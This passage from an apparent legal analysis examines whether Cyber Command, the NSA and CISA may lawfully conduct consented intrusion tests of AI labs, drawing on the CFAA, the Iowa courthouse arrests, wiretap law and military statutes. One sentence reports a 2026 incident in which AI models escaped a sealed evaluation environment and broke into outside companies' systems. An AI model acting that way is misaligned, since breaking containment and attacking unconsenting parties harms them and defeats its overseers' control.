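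In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021), a law professor who had urged the court to adopt a technical test, thinks the majority left lower courts to work out what counts as a closed gate. He thinks the right dividing line is probably whether users must prove their identity with a password or similar credential. Davis and Biller (2022), in *Air Force Cyber Law Primer*, a guide for military lawyers, go further, treating a gate as a technical barrier and concluding that breaking a company's policy or terms of service can't by itself be a violation of the CFAA. Testers would be unwise to rely on that conclusion. The defendant in *Van Buren* had a working login, whereas an outside tester's only permission comes from the contract, so a judge might pay more attention to its terms.

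The decision also limits how far the CFAA protects the lab's customers. If the agreement gives the team access to a folder of customers' conversations, and an NSA specialist reads them out of curiosity about a foreign customer, the specialist probably hasn't violated the CFAA under the majority's reasoning. Limits on that kind of reading have to come from other law, mainly the Fourth Amendment and the rules on intelligence collection.

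### When permission ends

The end date is the clearest time limit, since the team has no permission once the three weeks are over. Schneier's *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA* (2021) notes that the ruling doesn't protect former employees who get into their old work systems, because their access has been revoked. A tester who continues after the end date is in much the same position.

The legal effect of limits on working hours is less certain. Justice Barrett rejected Justice Thomas's view that the statute's definition of exceeding authorized access reaches "time and manner" restrictions. If a team is allowed to work only at night but logs in at noon during the agreed three weeks, it might therefore have broken its contract but not the statute. That distinction is not a safe basis for planning a test, however, because the ruling concerned an employee who already had access.

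The lab can also withdraw its permission early, for example because a customer complains or a server starts to fail. Testers who know about the withdrawal and keep going risk committing the access offence. Programs they planted could also keep running and sending information back, and removing them might require entering the network again, which the testers no longer have permission to do. The agreement should specify who can stop the test, how the order reaches the testers, and what cleanup they may do afterwards.

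AI tools make it harder to keep a test within its limits. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into outside companies' systems. OpenAI had not meant the models to attack anyone else. It could consent to attacks on its own test environment, but not on the other companies' systems.

### Whose permission the team needs

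The lab's chief executive can open only what the lab controls. In the running example, the team would need permission from several parties:

- The lab must agree to the testing of its own machines, accounts and offices. The person who signs needs authority to bind the company, which a manager in the security department may not have.
- The cloud company must agree to any testing that its contract with the lab doesn't already allow. The lab might be able to permit attacks on the virtual machines it rents. It couldn't permit an attack on the software that separates one customer from another, or on another customer's machines.
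- Suppliers must agree if the team will enter their computers. A firm that maintains the lab's cooling systems may have a remote connection into the lab's network. Testers who follow that connection back to the supplier have left the systems the lab controls.
- Staff must agree to the testing of their personal devices. An engineer may open a deceptive email on her own phone, and the lab's control over her work account doesn't extend to her family photographs. The statute's definition of a computer leaves out typewriters and pocket calculators but not phones.

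Staff can give permission without learning when a test will happen. A lab could use a written policy to ask employees who use their own phones for work to accept occasional testing, and exclude from testing the phones of those who refuse. This would preserve some of the surprise that Gekker and colleagues want.

The cloud company's permission may be the hardest to get, since a test that interferes with a shared machine could affect customers who know nothing about the lab. Military lawyers have faced a similar problem with the Defense Department's own data. Davis and Biller warn that moving this data to commercial cloud servers raises CFAA issues, because the department's cyber teams then work on networks it doesn't own. They tell military lawyers to look at the contract. For an AI lab, the lawyers would have to check that the lab's contract with the cloud company lets it give the permissions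 it promises in the test agreement.

### The Iowa courthouse arrests

In 2019 two testers went to jail because of a dispute over who could give permission for their work. Iowa's state court system had hired Coalfire, a Colorado security firm, to test its buildings and computer systems. After midnight on 11 September, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the Dallas County Courthouse, and local officers arrested them. The sheriff accused them of burglary, a felony with a maximum sentence of five years, and possession of burglary tools.

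The state courts had approved a test, but Iowa's counties own and guard the courthouses and provide the courts with space (Associated Press, 2019). The Dallas County courthouse also contained county offices unrelated to the courts, and nobody had told the sheriff about the test. After the arrests, a court employee phoned the sheriff to ask for the two men's release, but they went to jail before being released on bond.

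The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarizes a hearing held a few weeks later and shows that the paperwork had left many questions open. The contract allowed lockpicking, but court officials said they had expected the testers to pick locks only in areas the courts controlled. Testing outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. needed the courts' approval, and officials knew of no request for it. During a 2015 job, someone had told Coalfire that the courts didn't control the courthouses, but officials weren't sure anyone had repeated this in 2019. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no court lawyer had reviewed it.

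An outside law firm investigated for the courts and found the contract ambiguous, but found no deception by Coalfire or the court administrators, according to a later Associated Press (2019) report. The firm thought the courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw, but was unsure whether that authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The Iowa Supreme Court then banned break-ins and after-hours entry by cybersecurity testers. It also required court administrators to consult local officials about tests and have a lawyer review every contract.

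The two men were free of all criminal charges by early February 2020, according to Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020). They sued, alleging wrongful arrest and defamation (Slashdot, *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*). Under the agreement that ended the case on 21 January 2026, the defendants would pay $600,000 and the testers would drop the lawsuit (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The testers said that the settlement confirmed their work had been authorized (*De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, 2026). But the settlement was not a court ruling, and it left open whether the state courts could consent to a night-time break-in at a county building.

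An AI lab could easily make the same mistake if it rents two floors of an office building where the landlord hires the guards, or keeps its servers in a data centre shared with other companies. The lab alone could not authorize testing of the lobby or loading dock. Even with perfect paperwork, police might still arrest a tester carrying lockpicks at midnight, so the agreement should name a person with authority who will answer the phone and whom the landlord and police already know.

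### The exemption for government agencies

Government testers might also have a defence that doesn't depend on consent. Under section 1030(f), the CFAA "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a US intelligence agency or of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency. An intrusion test could plausibly count as "protective", so an NSA employee who deliberately entered another cloud customer's machine during the test might have a defence under the CFAA even without that customer's permission.

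Judging by its text, this exemption seems to cover activity that agencies already have the power to conduct, rather than give them a new power, because it removes a prohibition and applies only to activity that is "lawfully authorized". The Congressional Research Service describes it as covering "otherwise permissible" law enforcement activities, and an older manual from the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section similarly calls it an exclusion for lawfully authorized activities.

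The best argument for reading the exemption as a grant of power is that Congress must have expected agencies to hack, since the exemption would accomplish little if they needed separate permission for each computer they entered. But an agency can have general authority to gather foreign intelligence without having authority to test an American company's defences. According to Picard, CIA director John Brennan explained in a 2014 letter that the exemption lets the agency carry out any lawful investigation, but that doesn't establish which investigations are lawful.

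A government lawyer could argue more modestly that an order from the president or an agency's director is enough to make an activity "lawfully authorized". Under that reading, the president could satisfy the exemption by signing a memorandum, and the word "lawfully" would add very little, especially if the order went beyond what Congress has allowed the agency to do.

The exemption is harder for Cyber Command to use. The CFAA doesn't define "intelligence agency", and the National Security Act's list of the intelligence community includes the NSA but doesn't name Cyber Command. Picard thinks the exemption leaves out the military, partly because when Congress names some exceptions, courts infer that it meant no others. She also relies on *Nardone v. United States*, a 1937 case in which federal agents had tapped alcohol smugglers' phones. The Supreme Court held that a statute saying "no person"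 could intercept and disclose such calls applied to federal agents. Picard thinks courts would probably reject the argument that they should imply a similar exemption for military work because its purposes are so close to those of the agencies Congress named.

Davis and Biller draw a different lesson from the same case, in which the court recognised that a general law may not bind the government where applying it would take away an established power or produce an absurd result, such as a speeding ticket for a fire engine driver on the way to a fire. In their view, this reasoning explains why the government may carry out offensive cyber operations against hostile states. But they advise military lawyers to be careful about saying that the CFAA doesn't apply to an operation, because the operation probably has to be both abroad and aimed at known foreign actors. A test of a Californian AI lab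 would meet neither condition.

The joint team's members would therefore have different legal protection. NSA employees could at least argue that the exemption covers them, and Picard says soldiers assigned to the NSA and working under its authority could too. Soldiers working only for Cyber Command would have to rely on the lab's permission and everyone else's. Moving them to the NSA for three weeks might help with the CFAA, but their work would then be an NSA activity, for which the NSA would need its own authority.

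### The August 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August 2026 that makes ambitious use of section 1030(f) by letting private companies hack foreign criminals for the government. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the Justice Department and Homeland Security will vet the companies, sign contracts with them and approve each operation in writing. The companies may collect information by entering computers without the owners' permission, and may disrupt or destroy systems.

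The memorandum places the program within federal law enforcement's "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations", wording very close to that of the exemption in subsection (f), though it doesn't cite the subsection by number. It also orders the program to comply with section 1030. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, read the memorandum as an attempt to bring the companies within the exemption by keeping them under close government control. They point out that no court has directly decided whether the exemption protects private firms working for the government. Law enforcement agencies have usually disrupted criminal networks with a court's approval or with foreign partners, so judges have had little reason to decide how far the exemption goes.

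The memorandum contains no grant of immunity, so a company facing federal prosecution would have to persuade a court that the exemption covered its work. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *License to Hack?* (2026) overstates the protection when it says the memorandum purports to give companies immunity from federal prosecution. The alert has better support for its warning that the memorandum does not protect companies from lawsuits by people whose computers they damage by mistake.

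The program targets foreign criminal groups and doesn't authorize tests of American AI labs. If a company discovers that it has unintentionally targeted an American or a computer in the United States, it must stop, limit what it keeps and immediately report the mistake. The government must also obtain any legally required court order or other authorization before it approves activity directed at a US person. A private testing firm hired by a lab doesn't need the program, and the memorandum leaves companies free to do other lawful defensive work.

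The memorandum offers some evidence of how the executive branch understands the exemption. It ties every operation to the government's existing "lawful authorities", which fits the view that subsection (f) assumes the government already has the power to act. It also puts law enforcement in charge and limits the Department of War and the intelligence agencies to preventing clashes between operations. That is consistent with Picard's view that the exemption leaves out the military, although the Justice Department might have led a program about crime anyway.

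### Customers' conversations and recorded calls

The exemption in section 1030(f) applies only to section 1030. Testers who capture messages must also comply with the Wiretap Act, which covers communications in transit, and the Stored Communications Act, which covers private messages in storage. Davis and Biller explain that the boundary isn't always obvious, since an email that a server holds briefly during delivery still falls under the Wiretap Act.

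A program that the team installs to watch the lab's network for passwords may also capture a customer's question to the model. Testers from a government agency would be acting "under color of law", meaning with official authority, so the Wiretap Act would let them intercept a message if one party to it has consented beforehand. The lab can reasonably argue that it is a party to a customer's message to its model, since the customer is writing to the lab's own service. The argument is weaker for messages that the lab only carries between two customers. For emails among its employees, the lab could obtain the employees' consent through a workplace policy.

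Two other exceptions may not help. A communications provider's staff may intercept messages when they need to do so to run the service or protect the provider. The lab would have to show that NSA employees were acting for it in the same way, and a government team does not easily fit that role. The act also lets investigators, with the owner's permission, monitor a trespasser on a computer, but they may collect only messages to or from the trespasser, and the lab's customers aren't trespassers.

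A provider that stores conversations can authorize access to its own systems. But the Stored Communications Act also restricts when a provider that serves the public may disclose the contents of its customers' messages, and a lab that invited the NSA to read them might be disclosing them. The act makes an exception for disclosures needed to protect the provider's rights or property. To use it, the lab would have to argue that the NSA needed to read real conversations, even though fake ones might have worked as well.

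A cautious test would use fake customer data. Before the team arrives, the lab could create dummy customers with invented conversations and ask the testers to reach those files. It could also limit network monitoring to the testers' own traffic and that of a few employees who had agreed to it. Using dummy customers would make the test a little less realistic, because an attacker wouldn't avoid real ones, but reaching the dummy files would still prove the weakness.

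California, where many leading labs have offices, has stricter rules than federal law in some respects. Section 632 of the state's Penal Code makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. A tester might phone an engineer in San Francisco, pretend to work for the lab's computer help desk, and record the call for the final report. The federal Wiretap Act allows the tester to consent to the recording as a party to the call, but section 632 requires the engineer's consent too. The simplest solution is to take notes instead of recording.

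Section 502 of the same code, California's computer-crime law, covers misuse of data as well as unauthorized entry. Among other things, it applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, takes, copies or uses its data. If a lab allows a tester onto a server but not to copy customers' conversations from it, a tester who copies them might avoid liability under the CFAA by the reasoning in *Van Buren* but still be liable under section 502. A test agreement for a Californian lab should therefore give separate permission to enter a system and to copy particular data from it.

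Federal testers may have a defense against state prosecution. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, a state generally can't punish a federal officer for carrying out federal duties. In the classic case, *In re Neagle* (1890), a deputy US marshal guarding a Supreme Court justice in California had shot and killed a man who attacked the justice, and the Supreme Court upheld the marshal's release from state custody. Cooper and Chertoff describe this immunity as a protection for federal law enforcement and say it is unclear whether it extends to private companies working for the government.

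An NSA employee would have a stronger claim to immunity than a contractor, but she would have to show that testing the lab was part of her federal duties, and the lab's invitation wouldn't establish that. If no federal law or valid order made the test part of her job, she might have to defend herself in a California court over the recorded phone call.

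## Whether military cyber units may work on private networks

With everyone's permission, a Cyber Command team could enter an AI lab's network without violating the CFAA, but its commander would still have to show that the work was part of the military's job. Congress wrote the main statutes on military cyber operations with foreign attackers in mind, and none of them mentions consensual tests of an American company's network. Lawyers for the military half of the joint team therefore have to read a general statute broadly or treat the test as part of another agency's mission.

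### Section 394 and the defence of the country

Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, requires the Secretary of Defense to plan and coordinate military cyber operations, prepare the armed forces for them and, "when appropriately authorized to do so", conduct them. Their purpose must be "to defend the United States and its allies", which includes responding to malicious activity by a foreign power against the country or a US person, such as an American AI lab.

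A lawyer arguing for the test would begin with a change Congress made in 2018. The original 2015 wording let the secretary conduct an operation "in response to" a foreign power's malicious activity. Congress made defending the country the general purpose, with responding to an attack as one example. A test that helps keep Chinese intelligence away from a model's weights arguably defends the country before an attack. The same act made it national policy to give priority to protecting infrastructure critical to national security from foreign cyberattacks.

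Cyber Command also works on friendly networks abroad by invitation. *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, Chesney's 2020 essay for the Hoover Institution, cites teams sent to help Macedonia, Ukraine and Montenegro defend their networks. In 2021 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a standard framework for these "hunt forward" missions, including the agreements that partner countries must sign before a team arrives. If section 394 allows a team to search a consenting Macedonian ministry's network, the lawyer could ask why it wouldn't allow a team to work on a consenting Californian company's network.

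The opposing lawyer would answer that a hunt forward team looks for real foreign intruders, whereas a test team only imitates one. Related laws also focus on operations abroad. When Congress authorized Cyber Command in 2018 to act against continuing attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran, it limited the action to "foreign cyberspace". It used the same phrase in 2022 for operations to protect American critical infrastructure. Congress also requires an annual report that sorts the military's cyber operations by "adversarial country", and a test of an American lab would not fit any of those categories.

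Congress has passed specific laws when it wanted the military to work with companies. The 2018 act lets the secretary make voluntary arrangements with private firms to share information about attackers. A 2024 law created "tabletop" exercises in which the Pentagon and defence contractors discuss what they would do in simulated attacks modelled on real adversaries' abilities, without breaking into any systems. If section 394 already allowed full intrusion tests of any willing company, Congress would have had little need to authorize these much milder activities.

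That inference isn't conclusive, since Congress often authorizes things that are already legal in order to encourage them. Subsection (e) is a more serious obstacle because it rules out reading section 394 "to authorize specific military activities or operations". A supporter could reply that the section authorizes the general category and leaves each operation to an order from higher officials. But the same subsection preserves the secretary's other authority, which suggests that Congress expected the authority for a particular operation to come from another source.

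Section 394 doesn't specify who must give the "appropriate" authorization. Subsection (f) lets both the president and the secretary approve secret cyber operations, but a secretary who needs authorization to act can't easily supply it alone. This suggests that a test would need an order from the president or another act of Congress. NSPM-11 might serve as the order, but relying on it would be circular, because the statute requires authorization and the memorandum applies only as far as existing law allows.

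On balance, the text supports the opponents' view. Section 394 provides a credible defensive purpose for a test, but a cautious lawyer would want a second provision that covers work on a private American network.

### Cyber Command's charter and the president's own power

Section 167b, the command's charter, looks more promising at first. Congress rewrote the command's main mission in 2021. It had been to prepare cyber forces for their assigned missions, and is now to direct and coordinate military cyber operations that "defend and advance national interests in collaboration with domestic and international partners". An AI lab could be a domestic partner, and improving its security would probably advance national interests.

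But the charter mainly determines which headquarters runs cyber operations that the military may already conduct. "Domestic partners" could also mean the FBI and CISA, which work with the command on foreign threats. If the phrase permitted work for any American company, it would be hard to explain why Congress included the conditions in section 394.

The president might try to act without a statute. Chesney argues that the 2018 authorization against the four named countries isn't a complete list of what Cyber Command may do, and that the president can order some other operations under the executive and military powers the Constitution grants. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, holds that the president needs Congress's approval only for operations that amount to "war", which it judges mainly by whether they involve long and substantial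 fighting that puts American troops at risk. By that standard, most cyber operations fall far short of war, and a test that a company invited certainly would.

That reasoning answers the objection that the president is fighting a war without Congress, but nobody would raise that objection to a test. Chesney was writing about operations in foreign networks and found no obvious general American law likely to constrain them much. Several such laws constrain operations inside the United States, including restrictions on soldiers enforcing the law and on what the military may spend.

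Congress might also learn of a test late. Chesney explains that the secretary must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours of a sensitive cyber operation, but the rule covers operations intended to have an effect abroad. If the test counted as a military cyber operation at all, it would belong in the secretary's quarterly briefing, perhaps weeks after the test ended.

### The Pentagon's own red teams

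The Department of Defense's red-team instruction, written for the department's own networks, has testers attack systems the department is buying, assess its live networks, and play the enemy in exercises. One paragraph also lets them support tests of "networks, systems, or resources" without requiring that the department own them, but the testers must be looking for weaknesses that could affect the department's information or systems. A lab's network might qualify if it held military data. The procedures that follow don't suit a private owner well, because they are written for organisations that belong to the department and send every assessment report to its cybersecurity officials. A lab that wanted to keep its weaknesses confidential would need different terms.

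One of the statutes behind the instruction comes closer to permitting work on private networks than the instruction itself does. Section 2224 of Title 10, the U.S. Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program* (2019), dates from 1999 and requires the secretary to run a programme to protect the department's information systems. The programme's strategy must include an assessment of weaknesses in "supporting nondefense information infrastructures" that are essential to the armed forces. The section also provides for joint exercises with outside organisations that manage critical systems the forces depend on.

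Here Congress was clearly thinking about networks that the military uses but doesn't own. If commanders relied every day on a lab's model to plan supply convoys, the Pentagon could argue that the systems running the model were essential and that testing them was part of the programme. The argument would be much weaker if soldiers used the lab's chatbot only to edit their emails.

Even for an essential system, section 2224 doesn't clearly authorize testing on a company's network. An "assessment" could mean interviews and a review of documents, and an exercise could take place on a copy of the network. The section also lists what the secretary's strategy must contain, which isn't quite the same as permission to enter a company's computers. If the company consents, though, reading section 2224 to allow testing seems more natural than stretching section 394 to cover every important American firm.

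### A request from a civilian agency

If the military has no mission of its own at the lab, it may be able to work for an agency that does. The Pentagon calls this defence support of civil authorities. It is best known for helicopters and field hospitals after hurricanes, but the department's directive on the subject also covers law enforcement support and "other domestic activities". A planned security test would have to fit into that last category. For the running example, the process would go roughly as follows:

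1. The lab asks CISA for a test. The Homeland Security Act lets CISA give technical assistance, on request, to organisations outside the federal government, so CISA has a mission that the military can support.
2. CISA sends the Defense Department a written request for specialists. The lab can't make this request itself, because a private company isn't a civil authority.
3. Defense officials judge the request by six criteria: whether the help is legal, whether anyone might use lethal force, how risky it is, what it costs, whether the department should be the one to provide it, and what it would do to the forces' readiness for their main job.
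4. The two agencies agree on who pays, and a senior defence official approves the mission.
5. The specialists carry out the test for CISA but stay under military command.

Congress has treated this route as relevant to cybersecurity. A 2018 law, reproduced in the notes to section 394 in the U.S. Code, ordered a pilot programme to simulate cyberattacks on critical infrastructure so that the Pentagon could respond better to civilian requests for help. The pilot drew on "Jack Voltaic", a series of exercises that the Army Cyber Institute ran with companies and with the cities of New York and Houston. But Congress had in mind requests made after an attack, and the pilot relied on modelling and simulation. A request to attack the real network of a company that had not been attacked would be a new use of the procedure, and a reluctant official could find good reasons to refuse it in the criteria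 on appropriateness and readiness.

CISA would usually pay the Defense Department under the Economy Act, which lets one federal agency buy goods or services from another. It would place an order and pay the actual cost. CISA must have money available for the purpose, and the department must be able to do the work. CISA must also decide that the order is in the government's best interest and that a commercial company couldn't do the work as conveniently or cheaply.

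That last condition makes the debate about skill a legal question. If commercial testers with the head start that Gekker and colleagues propose would be good enough, CISA should probably hire them. To order a Cyber Command team, CISA officials would need to write down what the team can do that a company can't, such as use classified knowledge of how a particular Chinese unit works.

The Economy Act doesn't expand CISA's mission, and the lab can't use it to order a test from Cyber Command itself, because the act covers transactions between agencies. If the lab paid Cyber Command directly, the command would normally have to pass the money to the Treasury and couldn't use it to cover the cost of the test.

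Section 1650 of the 2019 defence act set up a pilot under which the Pentagon could lend technical staff to Homeland Security without the usual repayment. Inside Cybersecurity's *Defense law requires Pentagon to assist DHS' NCCIC with 'non-reimbursable' resources* reported that the pilot was meant to help protect critical infrastructure and would run through 2022. The NCCIC was Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, whose work CISA has since taken over. Despite the headline, the wording quoted in the article authorized the loans but didn't require them.

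A similar law would suit the running example because a Cyber Command specialist on loan to CISA would work on CISA's mission, under CISA's direction, and CISA wouldn't have to pay for the help. The ACLU seemed willing to accept a similar arrangement in 2012. But the pilot had a 2022 end date, so a test in 2026 could use this arrangement only if the pilot was extended or a newer law allows it. Otherwise, CISA would have to rely on an ordinary paid request.

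### Training as a reason to enter

Military hackers need practice, and a leading AI lab would be an unusually good place to get it. One argument for allowing the work is that the team enters the lab mainly to improve its own skills, and the list of weaknesses it gives the lab is a useful by-product. Section 394 offers some support, because it requires appropriate authorization for conducting operations but not for making forces ready for them. Section 167b makes Cyber Command's commander responsible for training joint cyber forces and for their readiness to fight.

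Under section 2012 of Title 10, military units may provide services to organisations outside the Defense Department when the help is incidental to their training. For example, Army engineers can practise by building a road that a rural community needs. Most of the eligible organisations are governments and certain charities and youth groups. The defense secretary can approve others case by case, and an AI lab would need such an approval.

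The other conditions are sensible but awkward for a rich company. The work must meet a real training need, and the people doing it should generally practise their own military specialty. The help must not add significantly to the cost of the training. It also must not be reasonably available from a commercial provider, unless the provider that would otherwise do the work agrees to let the military do it. Irregular and its competitors might be reluctant to give up a contract with a leading lab.

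A short exercise could meet these conditions if the team had to practise against large computing clusters anyway and had no realistic copy to attack. Quarterly tests like those Nevo proposes, with the lab choosing the targets and the team returning to check the repairs, would look more like a free security service than training. The work becomes harder to justify as training as the lab's needs determine more of the schedule.

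### Why a test isn't law enforcement

Congress passed the Posse Comitatus Act in 1878, after years in which federal troops had policed the defeated South. The act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to "execute the laws" unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The act doesn't cover the Coast Guard or National Guard members under a governor's command. A related law, Section 275 of Title 10, requires the Pentagon to have rules that bar service members helping the police from taking a direct part in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activities unless another law allows it.

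Soldiers can do a great deal inside the United States without executing the laws. In 1973, the military helped federal officers surround armed Native American activists during a standoff at Wounded Knee, South Dakota. In the cases that followed, courts asked overlapping questions about whether civilian officers had made direct active use of soldiers to enforce the law, whether the military's involvement had pervaded the civilian operation, and whether soldiers had subjected citizens to power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory".

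An invited test should pass on all three questions. The team is looking for faulty software and weak passwords, and is not investigating a suspect. The lab can end the test with a phone call, and nobody faces a penalty if the defences fail. A compulsory test of the kind Mitch and colleagues describe would be different, because soldiers would be helping a regulator enforce a legal duty. A law creating that duty should therefore expressly allow military testers to take part.

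The legal position could change if the team found evidence of a crime. For example, a Cyber Command specialist searching an engineer's files for passwords might find messages offering to sell the model's weights. Section 271 of Title 10 lets the military give civilian police relevant information that it collects "during the normal course of military training or operations". If the specialist found the messages while doing the agreed work, this section would probably allow the military to pass them on, although privacy rules might still restrict what it could report.

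The danger starts if prosecutors then influence the test. For example, an FBI agent might thank the specialist and ask her to look through the engineer's other folders before the three weeks run out. She would then be searching for evidence at the request of the police, which is very close to the direct participation section 275 is meant to prevent. The lab's consent to a security test wouldn't make it appropriate for her to act as an investigator.

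A federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Dreyer* (2015). A Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent in Georgia had searched a file-sharing network for child sexual abuse images on computers anywhere in Washington state, whether or not their owners had military ties. He found a suspect and passed the lead to civilian police. The court held that the search broke the limits on military involvement in civilian law enforcement, but it didn't exclude the evidence from the trial. Unlike someone running a genuine security test, the agent was looking for criminals from the start, but the decision shows that the limits apply to searches over a network as well as to soldiers' physical operations.

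The test agreement can reduce the risk by requiring testers who find signs of a crime to stop looking at that material and tell a named military lawyer. The lawyer would decide whether the law allowed or required a report. The FBI would conduct any further search, using its own staff and, where necessary, a warrant.

### Whether the military may spend the money

Section 1301 of Title 31 requires agencies to spend money only on the purposes Congress set, even when an activity is useful and nobody objects to it. Government auditors normally ask whether an expense is logically connected to the purpose of the fund that pays for it, whether another law prohibits it, and whether Congress has provided a different fund for the same thing.

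The Pentagon learned in the 1980s that calling an activity an exercise doesn't mean the military's ordinary operating budget can pay for it. During manoeuvres in Honduras in 1983 and 1984, American forces trained Honduran soldiers and gave medical care to civilians, and charged the costs to that budget. The agency now called the Government Accountability Office accepted that the two armies needed some instruction to exercise together safely. But it concluded that much of the training was foreign military aid, for which Congress had provided separate money with separate conditions.

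An auditor could examine a test of an AI lab in the same way. If the Cyber Command team spent three weeks practising techniques it needed for its assigned missions, its normal budget might properly cover the salaries and travel. If it spent most of that time writing repair advice for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the auditor could conclude that the command had used defence money for work that CISA or the company should have paid for. An agency that charges the wrong fund can sometimes correct its accounts, but if it has no proper fund available, it may have violated the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money they don't have.

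In the running example, the lab's invitation wouldn't be enough to send the military half of the team. The safest plan under current law would be for the lab to invite CISA, and for CISA to request a few Cyber Command specialists and pay for them under the Economy Act. CISA's request would name the skills it couldn't buy commercially. The specialists would work on CISA's test, with written instructions not to take tasks from criminal investigators.

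If the armed forces depended on the lab's model, the Pentagon could instead argue that section 2224 allows it to test, at its own expense, the systems that run the model. That argument wouldn't automatically cover the research network where the lab was training its next model, because the military wouldn't be using that model yet. The military might therefore have the weakest legal case for testing the network that held the weights foreign spies would most like to steal.

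## Whether the NSA may test a private firm

The NSA has protected computers for decades, but mostly the government's, so its half of the joint team may not have an easier case than Cyber Command's. Congress has recently told the agency to help keep foreign states from stealing American AI. Anyone who wants the NSA to test labs has to show that this help can include breaking into a lab's computers with the lab's consent.

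### The NSA's two jobs

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and President George W. Bush revised in 2008, sets out what each intelligence agency does. Section 1.7(c) gives the NSA's director the agency's two main jobs, which are to collect signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes and to act as the "National Manager" for national security systems.

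An invited test doesn't look like signals intelligence, because it would show whether a lab's engineers fall for deceptive emails, not what Chinese hackers are planning. The NSA can use signals intelligence to help a lab without entering its network. For example, if intercepted messages show that a Chinese unit has stolen an engineer's password, the agency can arrange a warning for the lab.

Section 1.7(c) only lets the NSA collect signals intelligence for counterintelligence purposes, not carry out counterintelligence in general, most of which belongs to the FBI inside the United States. This limits how far a supporter could rely on the word "counterintelligence", even though the order defines it to include activities that protect against foreign espionage and an intrusion test is arguably one of them. Calling the test intelligence work would also bring in the order's limits on collecting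 information about Americans.

The NSA's defensive job includes examining systems for weaknesses, but it covers government systems rather than a private firm's networks. National Security Directive 42, which President George H. W. Bush signed in 1990, made the NSA's director responsible for examining the government's national security systems and judging how easily foreign powers could exploit them. The White House restated this role in NSPM-12 in June 2026.

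Under section 3552 of Title 44, a national security system must be used or operated by a federal agency, its contractor or another organisation acting on the agency's behalf. It must also do a particular kind of work, such as intelligence, codebreaking, commanding troops or handling classified information. Routine business systems, such as payroll, don't qualify merely because a military agency depends on them.

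A private company can therefore operate a national security system. If the lab in the running example kept a copy of its model on a classified Pentagon network, the NSA could probably examine that copy under its existing powers, after notifying the Pentagon. The network where the lab trains its next model for the public wouldn't qualify, because the lab isn't acting for an agency there. The definition depends on whose work the system does, even though the weights on the training network might be worth more to a foreign spy than anything on the Pentagon's.

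The boundary is less clear where the two networks meet. In NSPM-11, the White House told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the lab's engineers send updates from their development network to the Pentagon's copy, a government lawyer could argue that the machines that prepare the updates are part of the national security system and that the NSA may examine them too. That argument might cover a few servers, but it would be hard to extend to everything an intruder could reach from them.

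### Why Congress gave civilian computers to another agency

The NSA briefly had a wider role after Reagan signed a directive in 1984 that put its director in charge of protecting sensitive government information, even when it wasn't classified. The directive also envisaged government help for private companies whose systems mattered to national security. Defence and intelligence officials later asked commercial database companies about restricting foreigners' access to unclassified material, which alarmed the companies, librarians and members of Congress.

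Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), responsible for writing security standards for the government's civilian computers, but not for national security systems. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice, and it could help private companies apply the results of its work when they asked. Bush's 1990 directive replaced Reagan's and limited the NSA director's role to national security systems.

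Congress has since replaced much of the 1987 act but kept its division of responsibility. NIST still writes the standards for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the intelligence community handle security for their own systems.

None of this forbids the NSA to help a private company. The 1987 act dealt with federal computers, and Congress passed it to stop the NSA from controlling civilian security, not from contributing to it. But the history weakens the claim that the NSA's defensive job naturally extends to any network important to the country. Congress didn't want the agency to set the rules for the Agriculture Department's computers, so it is hard to argue that the same job already covered a private company's computers.

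### Lending specialists, and the bar on the CIA

Section 2.6 of Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to provide equipment, technical knowledge and expert staff to any other federal department or agency. The general counsel of the providing agency or its department must approve the use of expert staff in each case. The section also allows agencies to give law enforcement and civil authorities any other help that the law does not prohibit.

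A lab can't use section 2.6 itself, because it is neither a federal agency nor a civil authority. CISA can use it, so CISA could borrow NSA specialists for a test much as it would borrow people from Cyber Command, and would probably have to pay for them in the same way.

Nevo wants the CIA to help lead the exercises, which raises an additional problem. Under the National Security Act of 1947, the agency's director has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no "internal security functions", a phrase the act doesn't define. Congress mainly feared creating a secret police force, and a CIA programmer looking for software flaws at a lab's invitation would be doing something very different. The case against involving the CIA is much stronger if its officers pose as recruiters and try to bribe the lab's engineers, because that would be a spying operation against Americans inside the United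 States, even if only a simulated one.

Congress may extend the restriction to the Director of National Intelligence, one of the officials whom NSPM-11 directs to form partnerships with AI companies. Section 308 of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would apply the same wording to the Director. The NSA's own statutes contain no equivalent bar, but that doesn't give the agency a mission to test private firms.

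### The AI Security Center and its guidance

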